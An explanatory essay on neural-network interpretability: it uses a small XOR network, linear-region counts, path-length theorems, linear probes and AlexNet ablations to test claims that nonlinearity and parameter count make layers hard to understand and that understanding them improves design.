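# Why neural networks are hard to understand layer by layer, and whether understanding them helps to build better ones

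## The argument and what it calls opaque

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small computing units arranged in successive layers. It takes in numbers that describe an input, such as the brightness of each point in a photograph. Each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before it, and the last layer gives the output, such as the probability that the photograph shows a dog. Engineers decide how many units there are and how they connect, but an automatic procedure called training sets the parameters, the numbers that determine what each unit computes. Training adjusts these parameters until the outputs fit a large collection of examples.

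The procedure produces a working function that nobody wrote. Soon after such networks began to beat other methods at recognizing objects in photographs, in 2012, some of the people who built them argued that the difficulty of understanding them was a practical problem. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) made this argument in one paragraph of *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*. They wrote that trained networks are hard to understand because they have many interacting nonlinear parts and, in modern networks, tens of millions of parameters. They also argued that finding out what the layers compute should suggest how to build better networks. Testing either claim requires knowing what the parts are and what makes them nonlinear.

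### What a layered network computes

A unit takes a list of numbers x1, x2, …, xn, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and adds one more number, the bias:

z = w1x1 + w2x2 + … + wnxn + b

It then passes z through a fixed nonlinear function. The result is the unit's activation, and the weights and biases are its parameters. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) describes the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, as the simplest of these functions and perhaps the most common. It leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). A linear function gives the same result whether one adds two numbers before applying it or after. ReLU is nonlinear because ReLU(1 − 1) is 0, while ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) is 1.

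The units in a layer process the same inputs in parallel and pass their activations to the next layer. Any layer between the input and the output is an intermediate layer, also called a hidden layer. The list of a layer's activations for a given input is that layer's representation of the input.

A very small network shows all of this at work. Jurafsky and Martin take it from an earlier textbook by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues. It has two inputs, two intermediate units and one output:

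h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2h2

There are nine parameters here, six weights and three biases, two of which are zero. For the four possible inputs of 0s and 1s the network computes these values:

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. Logicians call this function "exclusive or". It is historically important because a single unit cannot compute it, as Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969. Suppose a unit outputs 1 when w1x1 + w2x2 + b is above zero, and 0 otherwise. It outputs 0 for (0, 0) only if b is zero or negative. It outputs 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1) only if w1 + b and w2 + b are both above zero, which means their sum, w1 + w2 + 2b, is also above zero. Since b is not positive, w1 + w2 + b is at least as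 large as that sum, so the unit also outputs 1 for (1, 1), where the correct output is 0. On a graph of the four inputs, no straight line separates the two points where the output should be 1 from the two where it should be 0.

The intermediate layer solves this problem by moving the points. It gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same representation, h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, so a straight line can then separate the "yes" cases from the "no" cases.

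AlexNet does the same kind of arithmetic on a far larger scale. Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues used it to win the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, with an error rate of 16.4% against 26.1% for the runner-up. The early layers of such a network are convolutional, which means that each unit takes its input from a small patch of the image and that the same set of weights, called a filter, is used at every position. Each filter produces a grid of activations, called a channel. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a close relative of AlexNet that takes in 224 by 224 points in three colours, about 150,000 numbers, and turns them through eight layers into 1,000 probabilities, one for each class of object.

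### How training sets the parameters

Jurafsky and Martin simply stipulate the nine parameters of the example. Nobody could do that for AlexNet. Training starts instead from more or less arbitrary values and a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. For each parameter w it computes the derivative of the loss, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if w rose a little, and moves w the opposite way:

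new w = old w − ε × (derivative of the loss with respect to w)

The learning rate ε sets the size of the step.

Suppose the weight from h2 to the output in the example network were −1 instead of −2. For the input (1, 1), the output would be 2 − 1 = 1 instead of the correct 0. If the loss is the square of the error, it is also 1, and its derivative with respect to this weight is 2 × (1 − 0) × h2 = 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight moves from −1 to −1.2. If nothing else changed, the output would fall to 0.8 and the loss to 0.64, but all nine parameters move in the same step, each according to its own derivative.

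Zeiler and Fergus trained their network in this way on 1.3 million photographs, in batches of 128. They went through the whole collection 70 times, which took around twelve days on one graphics processor. No one specified what any intermediate unit should compute.

### The argument in four premises

The case that Yosinski and colleagues make, together with its forerunner in Zeiler and Fergus, rests on four premises.

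1. A network consists of many interacting nonlinear parts, and this makes it hard to follow.
2. The number of trained parameters, 60 million in AlexNet, makes it harder still.
3. Intermediate layers nevertheless hold structure that people can identify.
4. Knowing that structure suggests improvements, and does so better than trial and error.

The word "interacting" is important in the claim about nonlinear parts. Yosinski and colleagues note that what one unit contributes to the network's output depends on the other units in its layer. This is true even in the example network. When the input changes from (0, 1) to (1, 1), h1 doubles, yet the output drops from 1 to 0 because h2 is now active too. Someone who watched only h1 would wrongly expect the output to rise. This confusion is quick to clear up with two intermediate units, but the premise about parameters is in effect that AlexNet has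 too much to keep track of for anyone to clear it up.

In their 2015 paper, Yosinski and colleagues gave evidence of identifiable structure. They wrote a program that displays the activations of every layer while a person moves in front of a webcam, and ran it on a near copy of AlexNet. One of the 256 channels in the fifth convolutional layer, number 151, became active wherever a face appeared, and it stayed active through changes of size, pose and lighting. It also responded to the faces of a cat and of lions. None of the 1,000 classes in the training data is "face". Their explanation is that detecting faces helps the network to identify other classes. They also report channels that respond to text, flowers, fruit and shoulders. Zeiler and Fergus had already described a progression in their own network, from corners and edges in the second layer through textures in the third to dog faces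 in the fourth and whole objects in the fifth. Yosinski and colleagues acknowledge that some channels correspond to no natural part of a scene, and that the network may divide up the world differently from the way people do.

The premise about improvement has a strong and a weak version. Zeiler and Fergus hold the strong one. Without a clear understanding of how networks work, they write, "the development of better models is reduced to trial-and-error." Yosinski and colleagues say only that understanding is one key way to improve models, and their example is the change that Zeiler and Fergus made to AlexNet's first layers after looking at pictures of what those layers responded to. The weak version is easier to believe, and a single good example would be enough to support it. The strong version compares understanding with trial and error, so testing it would require knowing how well trial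 and error does on the same problem. Yosinski and colleagues used trial and error themselves in their 2015 paper when they chose settings for their method of making pictures. They tried 300 random combinations, looked at the results and kept four.

Some of these premises could be true and others false. Networks could be as hard to follow as the first two state, even if understanding their layers did not help anyone design better ones. But if intermediate layers had no structure that people could recognize, no one could understand them well enough to improve networks that way. The argument therefore requires that understanding networks be difficult enough to be rare but still possible.

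The nonlinearity blamed for making networks hard to understand is also what engineers want from the units. Without its two ReLUs, the example network outputs (x1 + x2) − 2(x1 + x2 − 1), which simplifies to 2 − x1 − x2. Its values for the four inputs are 2, 1, 1 and 0. The two layers have collapsed into one weighted sum, which is easy to read but does not compute "exclusive or". With enough nonlinear units, a network can approximate practically any function. Yosinski and colleagues name ReLU among the advances behind the recent success of neural networks, and one paragraph later they give nonlinear parts as a reason why people call networks black boxes. But the example network is readable even with its ReLUs, so the usefulness of nonlinearity is not enough to show that more accurate networks are always harder to understand, a claim with a literature of its own.

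### Secrecy and unintelligibility

People sometimes call a model opaque because its owner keeps it secret. A lender's confidential formula for scoring applicants, for example, might be only ten lines long, and publishing it would remove the opacity.

AlexNet is not opaque in that way, because Yosinski and colleagues released both their program and the trained network. They point out that a screen can show all the data flowing through the network, since even the layer with the most activations fits into a square of 550 by 550 pixels. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher Eamon Duede (2022) calls neural networks in general fully transparent in a mathematical sense, since every weight can be inspected, even when there are billions of them. Duede uses the phrase "semantically unintelligible" because people lack an interpretation of those numbers that explains how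 the parts combine to produce the output. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) make a similar distinction about training, citing Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine 'Thinks'* among other work. They argue that limited access cannot be the only problem, since researchers with full access to the training process still do not understand it.

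Here, a model is opaque when people can read every number in it but cannot tell how it reaches its outputs.

Duede borrows a distinction from the philosopher Kathleen Creel between knowing which high-level rule turns inputs into outputs and knowing how the parts of the system carry that rule out. We can know both for the example network. The rule is "exclusive or". To carry it out, h1 counts the 1s in the input, h2 is above zero only when there are two 1s, and the output is the count, minus 2 if there are two 1s. Duede holds that nobody can know the rule for a deep network because the network develops it by itself during training. That reason seems too strong, since a reader could work out the example network's rule just as easily if gradient descent had arrived at the same nine numbers. When a network develops its rule in training, no designer can supply the explanation, but someone may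 still be able to find it afterwards.

How much a network's opacity matters depends on what people want the network for. Duede describes mathematicians who suspected a link between the geometry of knots and an algebraic quantity called the signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They then measured which inputs most affected its predictions, found three, and built a conjecture around them. A proof of the conjecture would not depend on the network, so the network's opacity did no harm. Opacity can matter to a doctor who must act on a network's diagnosis, or to an engineer who wants to improve the network, though this part of the literature pays little attention to engineers. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) lists trust, the search for causes, reliability in new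 surroundings, information for human decision-makers, and fairness as reasons people ask for interpretable models, but does not list the design of better models.

### Three senses of transparency

Lipton criticizes researchers for calling models interpretable or uninterpretable without defining what they mean. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model works, and it cannot be measured until someone specifies the kind of understanding. Lipton distinguishes three kinds, which he calls forms of transparency.

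*Simulatability* concerns the whole model. A model is simulatable if a person, given an input and the parameters, can in reasonable time step through every calculation that leads to the prediction.

*Decomposability* concerns the pieces. Each input, each parameter and each calculation must have an intuitive explanation of its own.

*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the learning procedure. People have it if they understand how the procedure behaves, for instance if they can prove that it will arrive at a unique solution even on data they have not yet seen. (Creel uses nearly the same name for something else, knowledge of the rule that a finished system follows.)

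People usually hold up linear models as interpretable. A linear model with 5,000 inputs multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. At ten seconds a multiplication, one prediction would take a person about fourteen hours, and nobody could hold the whole model in mind, so it is hardly simulatable. It looks decomposable, since each weight appears to give the strength of the association between one input and the outcome, but Lipton warns that such readings are fragile. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy and weak immunity, because the people most at risk are also the people who get vaccinated. Only algorithmic transparency is beyond dispute, because mathematicians understand the shape of the loss for linear models and can prove where training ends up.

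A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question. A question can be as simple as "is the diastolic blood pressure above 150?", so the individual parts are easy to understand. But a tree that is thirty questions deep on every branch has more than a billion endpoints. A person can follow a single case through it in a few minutes and still not understand the tree as a whole. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may come in two versions, one based on the size of the model and one based on the computation needed for a single prediction.

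The nine-parameter network passes both versions. It also passes for decomposability, as long as the inputs are 0s and 1s. It lacks algorithmic transparency, because even for a network this small, training is not guaranteed to find "exclusive or". If training starts with the four weights and two biases of the intermediate units all at −1, both units receive a negative sum for each of the four inputs and output zero. A small change in any of these parameters does not affect the output, so the derivatives are zero and gradient descent leaves the parameters unchanged. The output weights do not change either, because they multiply zeros. Only the output bias can change, and the network settles on an answer of about 0.5 for every input. Training may well find "exclusive or" from other starting points.

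In Lipton's view, human experts whom a model might replace, such as radiologists, have none of the three forms of transparency. Nobody can step through the calculations in a radiologist's brain, attach a meaning to each connection between its cells, or prove that its learning process converges. Radiologists can give reasons for a decision afterward, but Lipton adds that the process that produces those reasons may be distinct from the one that produced the decision. Explanations of this kind also exist for networks and can mislead in the same way. Anyone who rejects a network because it is a black box but accepts radiologists because they can explain themselves is using two meanings of "interpretable", requiring transparency from the network but only after-the-fact explanations from the radiologists.

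Lipton concludes from cases like these that, contrary to common opinion, linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep networks. A linear model keeps its advantage in algorithmic transparency, but it loses simulatability when it has very many inputs and decomposability when the inputs are themselves obscure. Obscure inputs matter more in practice than they may seem to, because a linear model often needs inputs that specialists have carefully engineered from the raw data to come near the accuracy of a deep network. Deep networks tend to work on raw or lightly processed data whose meaning is plain, such as the points of an image. Lipton, David Kale and Randall Wetzel found that linear models of hospital records could approach the performance of neural networks only with heavily engineered inputs. Another advantage of deep networks, Lipton argues, is that they form rich representations,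 which people can turn into pictures or use to group similar cases.

This shows that linear models can lose decomposability, but not that deep networks have it. Lipton's definition requires an intuitive explanation for every parameter and calculation, and in AlexNet only the inputs and outputs clearly have one. Yosinski and colleagues were trying to make sense of everything in between. Lipton also grants that linear models have the better record in the study of the natural world, though he knows of no theoretical reason why they must.

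The distinction helps separate two complaints that the 2015 argument runs together. The first is about size. No one could simulate a model with sixty million parameters by hand, even a linear one. The second is about interacting nonlinear parts, which make it harder to give any one part a meaning of its own, and could do so even in a fairly small network.

### The trained network and its training

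Lipton's third sense is more about how a model came about than about the finished model. Stein and Raidl, two philosophers of science, turn this into a distinction between two kinds of opacity. *Prediction opacity* means not knowing which patterns in the world a trained network encodes. *Learning opacity* means not understanding how its weights changed during training and why they changed that way.

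Either the training or its result can be opaque without the other. The linear model with 5,000 inputs has a well-understood training procedure, but nobody can take in the result as a whole. With the "exclusive or" network, a reader can fully understand the nine final numbers without knowing which starting values and sequence of steps led to them.

Stein and Raidl trace learning opacity to features that training shares with complex systems in nature. One is sensitivity to the starting point. The stalled network above is an extreme example. Another is feedback. In the worked step of gradient descent, the derivative for the weight from h2 to the output contained both the error and h2, which depend on the other parameters. Each weight's step therefore depends on the current values of the other parameters and affects their next steps. Training is also sensitive to the data. Stein and Raidl cite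 an experiment, published by Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang in 2017, in which a change to one training image reversed a network's predictions on 16 of 30 test images. The change was too slight to see, so no one could have predicted its effect by comparing the two versions of the image.

None of this opacity comes from missing information. A researcher who has the code, the settings and the data has a complete and exact description of the training process, which is more than a meteorologist ever has of the weather. But the researcher often cannot predict the general character of the outcome without running the process. Stein and Raidl conclude that some sources of opacity may be irreducible, because removing the sensitivity and the feedback would change how networks learn. Their argument is conceptual, and it is stronger for the fine detail of individual weights than for training as a whole.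 Physicists understand the pressure of a gas very well without being able to follow single molecules, and Stein and Raidl themselves suggest looking for the right coarser level of description.

The 2015 argument involves both kinds of opacity. Its claims about nonlinear parts, parameters and identifiable structure are about trained networks, but its claim that understanding helps improve networks is about designing and training the next one. Stein and Raidl expect that understanding training will help explain the trained network, because training produces it. Yosinski and colleagues need understanding of a trained network to help with design and training. Someone who has found a face detector in the fifth layer of AlexNet must still work out which change to the layers, the data or the training procedure would give a better network.

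## How nonlinearity makes a layer hard to understand

Without its ReLUs, the example network shrinks to one weighted sum. The same happens to a network of any depth. Write the weights of a layer as a matrix W, a table with one row for each unit, and its biases as a list b. If the units apply no nonlinear function, the first layer turns an input x into W1x + b1, and the second layer turns that into

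W2(W1x + b1) + b2 = (W2W1)x + (W2b1 + b2)

W2W1 is a matrix and W2b1 + b2 is a list of constants, so a single layer can compute the same result as the two layers. A third layer can be merged in the same way. The network that Zeiler and Fergus trained has about 150,000 input numbers and 1,000 outputs. Without its nonlinear functions, it would reduce to a table of some 150 million numbers, and the intermediate layers would need no separate explanation. Each number would be the weight of one point of the image, in one colour, for one class of object, and it would be the same for every photograph.

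Without a nonlinear function, the units of a layer would have no fixed content. An engineer could replace the layer's activations with any reversible mixture of them, build the reverse mixture into the next layer's weights, and get exactly the same outputs. There would then be no more reason to treat a single unit as the face detector than to treat some mixture of units as the face detector. ReLU removes this freedom because it acts on each unit separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, argues for this reason that individual units are meaningful places to look in the layers of current models that apply a nonlinear function unit by unit. So the nonlinear functions that supposedly make a layer hard to understand also give its units separate roles, though people may not be able to recognize those roles.

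### An input whose effect reverses

With the ReLUs in place, the same change to x1 can raise or lower the example network's output, depending on the starting input. This example uses fractions as inputs instead of 0s and 1s. For the input (0.5, 0.3), h1 is 0.8 and h2 is 0, so the output is 0.8. For (0.9, 0.3), h1 is 1.2 and h2 is 0.2, so the output is 1.2 − 0.4, which is also 0.8. Raising x1 by 0.1 increases the first output to 0.9 but reduces the second to 0.7.

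In a linear model, one weight tells a reader what x1 does. Here no single statement holds everywhere, even for a reader who knows all nine parameters. Averaging makes things worse: the average of the two effects is zero, which suggests that x1 does not matter at all. The correct answer has three parts:

| x1 + x2 | Active units | Output | Effect of raising x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | none | 0 | none |
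| between 0 and 1 | h1 | x1 + x2 | output rises |
| above 1 | h1 and h2 | 2 − x1 − x2 | output falls |

Each row describes a linear region. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) defines a linear region as a connected set of inputs, as large as possible, on which the network computes a single linear function. ("Linear" here allows an added constant, such as the 2 in the last row.) On a graph of x1 against x2, the regions are three parallel bands, as *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) also shows for a very similar network. Two units can be on or off in four combinations, but here h2 can't be on while h1 is off, because that would need a sum that is both above 1 and below 0.

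A network with N units has at most 2^N on-off patterns, and therefore at most 2^N linear regions. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that the inputs sharing a pattern form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents, which 2N linear inequalities define exactly. A ReLU network is thus a collection of linear models, one for each region. According to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), this view goes back to a 2010 paper by Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, though most interpretability researchers study single units or combinations of units instead.

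The weights of the linear function in a photograph's region therefore give an exact account of the network's output for that photograph. Another photograph may lie in a different region, where other weights apply. Theorists count regions because the count roughly measures how many separate accounts a complete explanation would need.

### Folding and the power of depth

Depth can make the count enormous. Take the function

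f(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 0.5)

for x between 0 and 1. Up to 0.5 it equals 2x. After that it equals 2 − 2x, so its graph goes up from 0 to 1 and back down to 0. It folds the interval in half and stretches the result to the original length. The inputs 0.3 and 0.7 both give 0.6, and nothing that comes after can tell them apart.

Applying f to its own output gives a graph with two peaks and four straight pieces, and the inputs 0.15, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.85 all give 0.6. Each further application doubles the number of pieces, so ten applications give 2^10 = 1,024 pieces on the interval, each less than a thousandth wide. Raising x increases the output on one piece and decreases it on the next. The ten applications need ten layers of two units, 20 units in all, because each layer's weights can include the factors 2 and −4 from the layer before.

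A network with all 20 units in one intermediate layer can make at most 21 pieces, because each unit switches on or off at no more than one point of the line. One layer would need 1,023 units to make 1,024 pieces. Both 20-unit networks have exactly 61 parameters, but the deep network makes more pieces because it applies its nonlinear functions to the results of earlier ones.

Montúfar and colleagues turned the folding idea into a general lower bound. With n0 inputs and L intermediate layers of n units each, where n is a multiple of n0, some choice of weights gives at least

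(n/n0)^(n0(L − 1)) × (number of regions that n lines, planes or their higher-dimensional equivalents can cut out of n0-dimensional space)

regions. For two inputs and five layers of four units, that is 4^4 × 11 = 2,816. A single layer of 20 units reaches at most 211. The bound grows exponentially with the number of layers but only polynomially with their width.

The extra regions a deep network gains by repeated folding can matter even when an approximation is enough, because a shallow network with fewer regions cannot always come close to the same function. *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) proves that for any positive whole number k, a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units can compute a function that every network with at most k layers and 2^k units misses by at least 1/64 on average. For k = 20, about 24,000 units are enough in the deep network, while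 a network with 20 layers needs more than a million to get a smaller error. The proof counts how often a function crosses the level 0.5. Stacking layers can multiply the number of crossings, while placing more units side by side only adds to it, so a shallow network of limited size stays on one side of the level over many intervals where the target crosses it.

These theorems are about expressive power, the range of functions that a family of models can represent. They prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Telgarsky adds that the theorems apply to a fairly small group of functions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, says the result's value is conceptual because it shows that stacking layers can create structure that shallow networks do not naturally produce.

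The folding network is also easy to understand. Describing it region by region takes 1,024 rules, but describing it layer by layer takes only one, "fold in half and stretch", repeated ten times. A network with many regions can therefore have a very short explanation, if someone works out what its intermediate layers do. This gives some support to the 2015 argument as a whole, though it weakens the link between nonlinearity and difficulty.

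### The length of a path through a random network

Raghu and colleagues were unhappy with constructions of this kind because nobody had shown that trained networks resemble them. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) instead examines how a network with random weights transforms a path of inputs. As the input moves gradually along a curve, such as an arc from one image to another, its representation in each layer also traces a curve, whose length can be measured. If the length grows from layer to layer, small changes in the input become large changes in later layers.

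Their theorem gives a lower limit on the average length. It assumes fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from all units in the layer before. The weights are random, with mean zero and variance σ²/k, where k is the number of units per layer, and the path must not run along a straight line. For a ReLU network, the published version has the average length after d layers growing at least in proportion to

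(σ√k / √(k + 1))^d

In a wide layer, the fraction is close to σ. Engineers usually initialize ReLU networks with σ² = 2, so the formula appears to imply growth by a factor of about 1.4 per layer, or 32 over ten layers.

That guarantee was wrong because the last step of the proof dropped a 2 from the denominator. Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick (2021) found the error in *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length*, and Raghu and colleagues confirmed it. With the 2 restored, the factor at the usual setting is about 0.7, so the theorem no longer guarantees any growth. Hanin and colleagues then proved that the length does not grow on average at this setting. With ten intermediate layers of 100 units each, and as many outputs as inputs, the average path comes out around 6% shorter than it went in. Length does grow exponentially with larger weights. Doubling all of them doubles the length once per layer,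 or 1,024 times over ten layers.

The correction concerns networks before training, and training changes the weights. Raghu and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with weights at the usual starting scale. Paths did not grow exponentially with depth at first, but by the end of training the weights were larger and paths did grow exponentially, except in a few layers that shrink the data by design. Batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations during training, kept the paths shorter. In their earlier *Survey of Expressivity in Deep Neural Networks* (2016), training shortened paths when the initial σ² was 16 and lengthened them when it was 3. Nonlinear layers can therefore amplify small changes exponentially, but whether they do depends on the size of the weights.

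### How many regions typical networks have

The main objection to the premise comes from counting linear regions in ordinary networks. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of the folding construction, and most of the regions vanished. Each fold has to fall in the right place in the output of the previous fold, so small errors in early layers spoil all the later ones. Montúfar and colleagues had correctly pointed out that the regions survive a sufficiently small disturbance, but noise of 0.1 is too large.

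Hanin and Rolnick proved that in networks with random starting weights, the average number of regions along a line segment is roughly proportional to the number of units, whether those units form two layers or twenty. A unit creates a boundary between regions wherever its weighted sum passes through zero. To create a thousand boundaries, the sum would have to rise and fall a thousand times, crossing zero each time. With weights of ordinary size and a random bias, it usually crosses zero a few times at most.

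They then trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images with 784 pixels each, until the networks classified 95% to 98% of new digits correctly. The number of regions along lines through the data started at about one per unit, dipped early in training, then recovered, staying within a small factor of its starting value. In a network with three layers of 32 units, a line typically crosses about 96 regions, although weights chosen for the purpose could cut it into more than 33,000.

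A harder task might force a network to use more of its capacity. In a second paper from the same year, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick tested this by training such a network to memorize random labels for random points in a plane. Their theory predicts 96²/2 = 4,608 regions in the plane at the start of training. The number rose only modestly as the network had more to memorize, and when the task became too hard, training failed instead of producing more regions. They conclude that a deep network's division of its inputs is not much more complex than that of a shallow network with the same number of units.

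In typical networks, each layer mostly does not multiply the complexity of the last, which removes one popular reason for thinking that networks are hard to understand. But the results do not address the kind of difficulty in the example network, where the reversal needed only two units.

The low counts of regions are for lines and planes, and the total number is not small in absolute terms. When a network has fewer units than inputs, as with 96 units and 784 inputs, the general bound in the second paper is 2^96. This is the number of possible on-off patterns, so the bound rules nothing out. The regions around a given input are also small. In the MNIST experiments, the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary stayed between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of units. The linear function that exactly describes the network at one digit may therefore stop applying after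 a slight change to the image.

Crossing a boundary usually matters less than it did in the example. It switches one unit on or off, and where hundreds of units contribute to the output, the linear function on the other side may be almost the same. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2022 analysis of trained networks which found that many regions have linear functions similar to those of their neighbours, so the number of regions may overstate how nonlinear a network is in practice.

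The evidence has limits that matter for AlexNet. The second paper's theorem excludes networks that reuse the same weights in several places, as convolutional layers do. Hanin and Rolnick expected similar results for those networks but had not proved them. For networks during training, they relied mainly on experiments with handwritten digits and random points. Within these limits, a more modest form of the premise holds. Nonlinear functions make the effect of any part depend on which other parts are active, and the number of situations to distinguish grows mainly with the number of units. Much of the difficulty that the 2015 argument attributed to nonlinearity therefore comes from nonlinearity and size together.

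### Simple readouts inside nonlinear networks

Another objection is that people can often read information from a layer with simple tools. A linear probe, a classifier trained to make predictions from a weighted sum of one layer's activations, frequently identifies the language of a text or the country it refers to. If nonlinearity made layers as hard to understand as the premise suggests, these probes should fail more often.

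The example network suggests one reason why it works. The output unit can only compute a weighted sum, so the intermediate layer has to produce activations whose weighted sum gives the right answer. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) builds a theory of transformers, the networks behind today's language models, on the same idea. Transformers contain many nonlinear functions, but they pass information along through linear steps. Each layer adds its results to the numbers in a running list. Matrices inside the network take that list as input, and a final matrix turns it into scores for the next word.

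Suppose one of these linear steps recovers a feature, such as "this text is about France", in every context. The step computes w · h, where h is the list of activations and w is a fixed list of weights. If the feature has the same value in two contexts, w · h must also be the same, so the activations can differ only in directions that don't change w · h. The information about France therefore always lies along the direction w, and a probe can find it there.

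The theorem assumes that a linear step recovers the feature, and its conclusion follows almost directly from that assumption. The theory therefore depends mainly on the claim that the design of transformers forces features into a form that a linear step can recover. To test this claim, Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division in arithmetic that wraps around to zero after 96, and replaced the final linear step with a small nonlinear network. The model answered about 95% of new problems correctly, while a linear probe on the same activations answered only about 20%. In some runs with different random starting weights, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the probe succeeded too. A nonlinear readout thus allows a linear arrangement without requiring one, which fits the theory, although a single arithmetic task is a narrow test.

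The results in language models were mixed. The researchers used the direction that a class's name produces in Llama 3 8B to sort sentences that only hint at the class, such as a mention of the Eiffel Tower for France. The best single component of the model sorted 83% of the sentences correctly for five countries, but only 52% for six emotions. Both are well above chance, though reporting only the best component makes the method look better than it is. The theory also leaves out features that act through nonlinear steps, such as the step that determines which earlier words a transformer draws on.

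Other work from 2026 suggests that many features, but not all, can be read linearly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists as unsolved why some features are linear and others are not, and why experiments find clearer linear structure in intermediate layers than in the last one. The final readout alone does not easily explain the second finding. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats linearity as a useful approximation and cites several kinds of exception, including features spread over several interacting parts of the space.

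There is also direct evidence that nonlinear functions obscure a layer to some degree. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) proves, for very wide networks, that concepts have a cleaner linear form in the weighted sums that enter the nonlinear functions than in the activations that leave them. In the paper's experiments, removing nonlinear functions from the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4 made linear probes generalize better to new kinds of cases, although the probes could evidently detect some information before the removal too.

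A successful readout shows that a layer contains some information, but not how the network computed it. A probe on the intermediate layer of the example network would find "exclusive or" without error, but it would not show that h2 stays at zero until the inputs add up to more than 1. That threshold makes the effect of x1 reverse.

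## How millions of tuned parameters make a layer hard to understand

A single parameter, the bias of h2, sets the threshold at which x1 reverses its effect. In a network with nine parameters, a reader can find it just by looking. AlexNet has about 60 million parameters, and reading them at one per second without a break would take almost two years. For a language model with 32 billion parameters, it would take about a thousand years.

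Millions of tuned parameters make a layer hard to understand for three reasons. The most obvious is their number, though a faster reader could cope with that. Second, different sets of parameters can produce exactly the same function, so the values a reader finds are partly arbitrary. Third, because the parameters are set by training rather than by a designer, a concept that people would recognize may be spread across many units instead of having its own.

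### What the number of parameters measures

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how much there is to understand. AlexNet's five convolutional layers apply each filter at every position of the image, so they do about 92% of the network's multiplications with 4% of its parameters. Nearly 90% of the parameters are in layers 6 and 7, which are fully connected.

Zeiler and Fergus removed or resized layers of AlexNet and trained each altered version from scratch. The table gives the top-1 error, the share of test photographs for which the network's most probable class was wrong. The approximate parameter counts follow from the layer sizes.

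| Version of AlexNet | Parameters | Top-1 error |
|---|---|---|
| all eight layers | 61 million | 40.5% |
| twice as many units in layers 6 and 7 | 153 million | 40.0% |
| half as many units in layers 6 and 7 | 27 million | 41.7% |
| without layer 7 | 44 million | 40.0% |
| without layers 6 and 7 | 12 million | 44.8% |
| without layers 3 and 4 | 59 million | 45.4% |
| without layers 3, 4, 6 and 7 | 10 million | 71.3% |

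Removing layers 6 and 7 cuts the network's parameters by about four fifths and raises the error by 4.3 percentage points. Removing layers 3 and 4 cuts them by less than 3% but raises the error slightly more. Removing all four layers leaves nearly as many parameters as removing only layers 6 and 7, but the network does far worse, so Zeiler and Fergus concluded that a minimum depth matters more than any individual section.

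The table measures only accuracy, but the versions with 27 million and 153 million parameters differ by less than two points. The extra 126 million parameters probably don't each need their own explanation, though even a network with 12 million parameters is still far too big to read.

In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2016), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained a convolutional network with about 1.6 million parameters on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, which fall into ten classes. Then they replaced every label with a random one and trained the same design again. Each network learned to match the label it was given for every training photograph. On new photographs, the network trained on real labels was right about 86% of the time, and the one trained on random labels about 10% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

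The first network must have picked up regularities that hold beyond its training data, but the second had none to pick up because its labels were random. Any full account of the second network's behaviour on the training photographs has to contain all 50,000 labels, or about 166,000 bits, and studying its layers could not yield a shorter account. The two networks have the same design and the same number of parameters, so we cannot tell from that number alone whether there is a rule to discover.

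Even very small networks can be hard to understand. In *From Compass and Ruler to Convolution and Nonlinearity*, Dagès, Lindenbaum and Bruckstein (2023) trained a network with only 39 parameters to estimate the radius (half the width) of a bright stripe in the middle of a row of 32 brightness values. The network slides one filter with five weights and a bias along the row, applies ReLU, and combines the results into an estimate using 32 output weights and a second bias. They wrote that they could not readily tell from the trained weights how the network did it.

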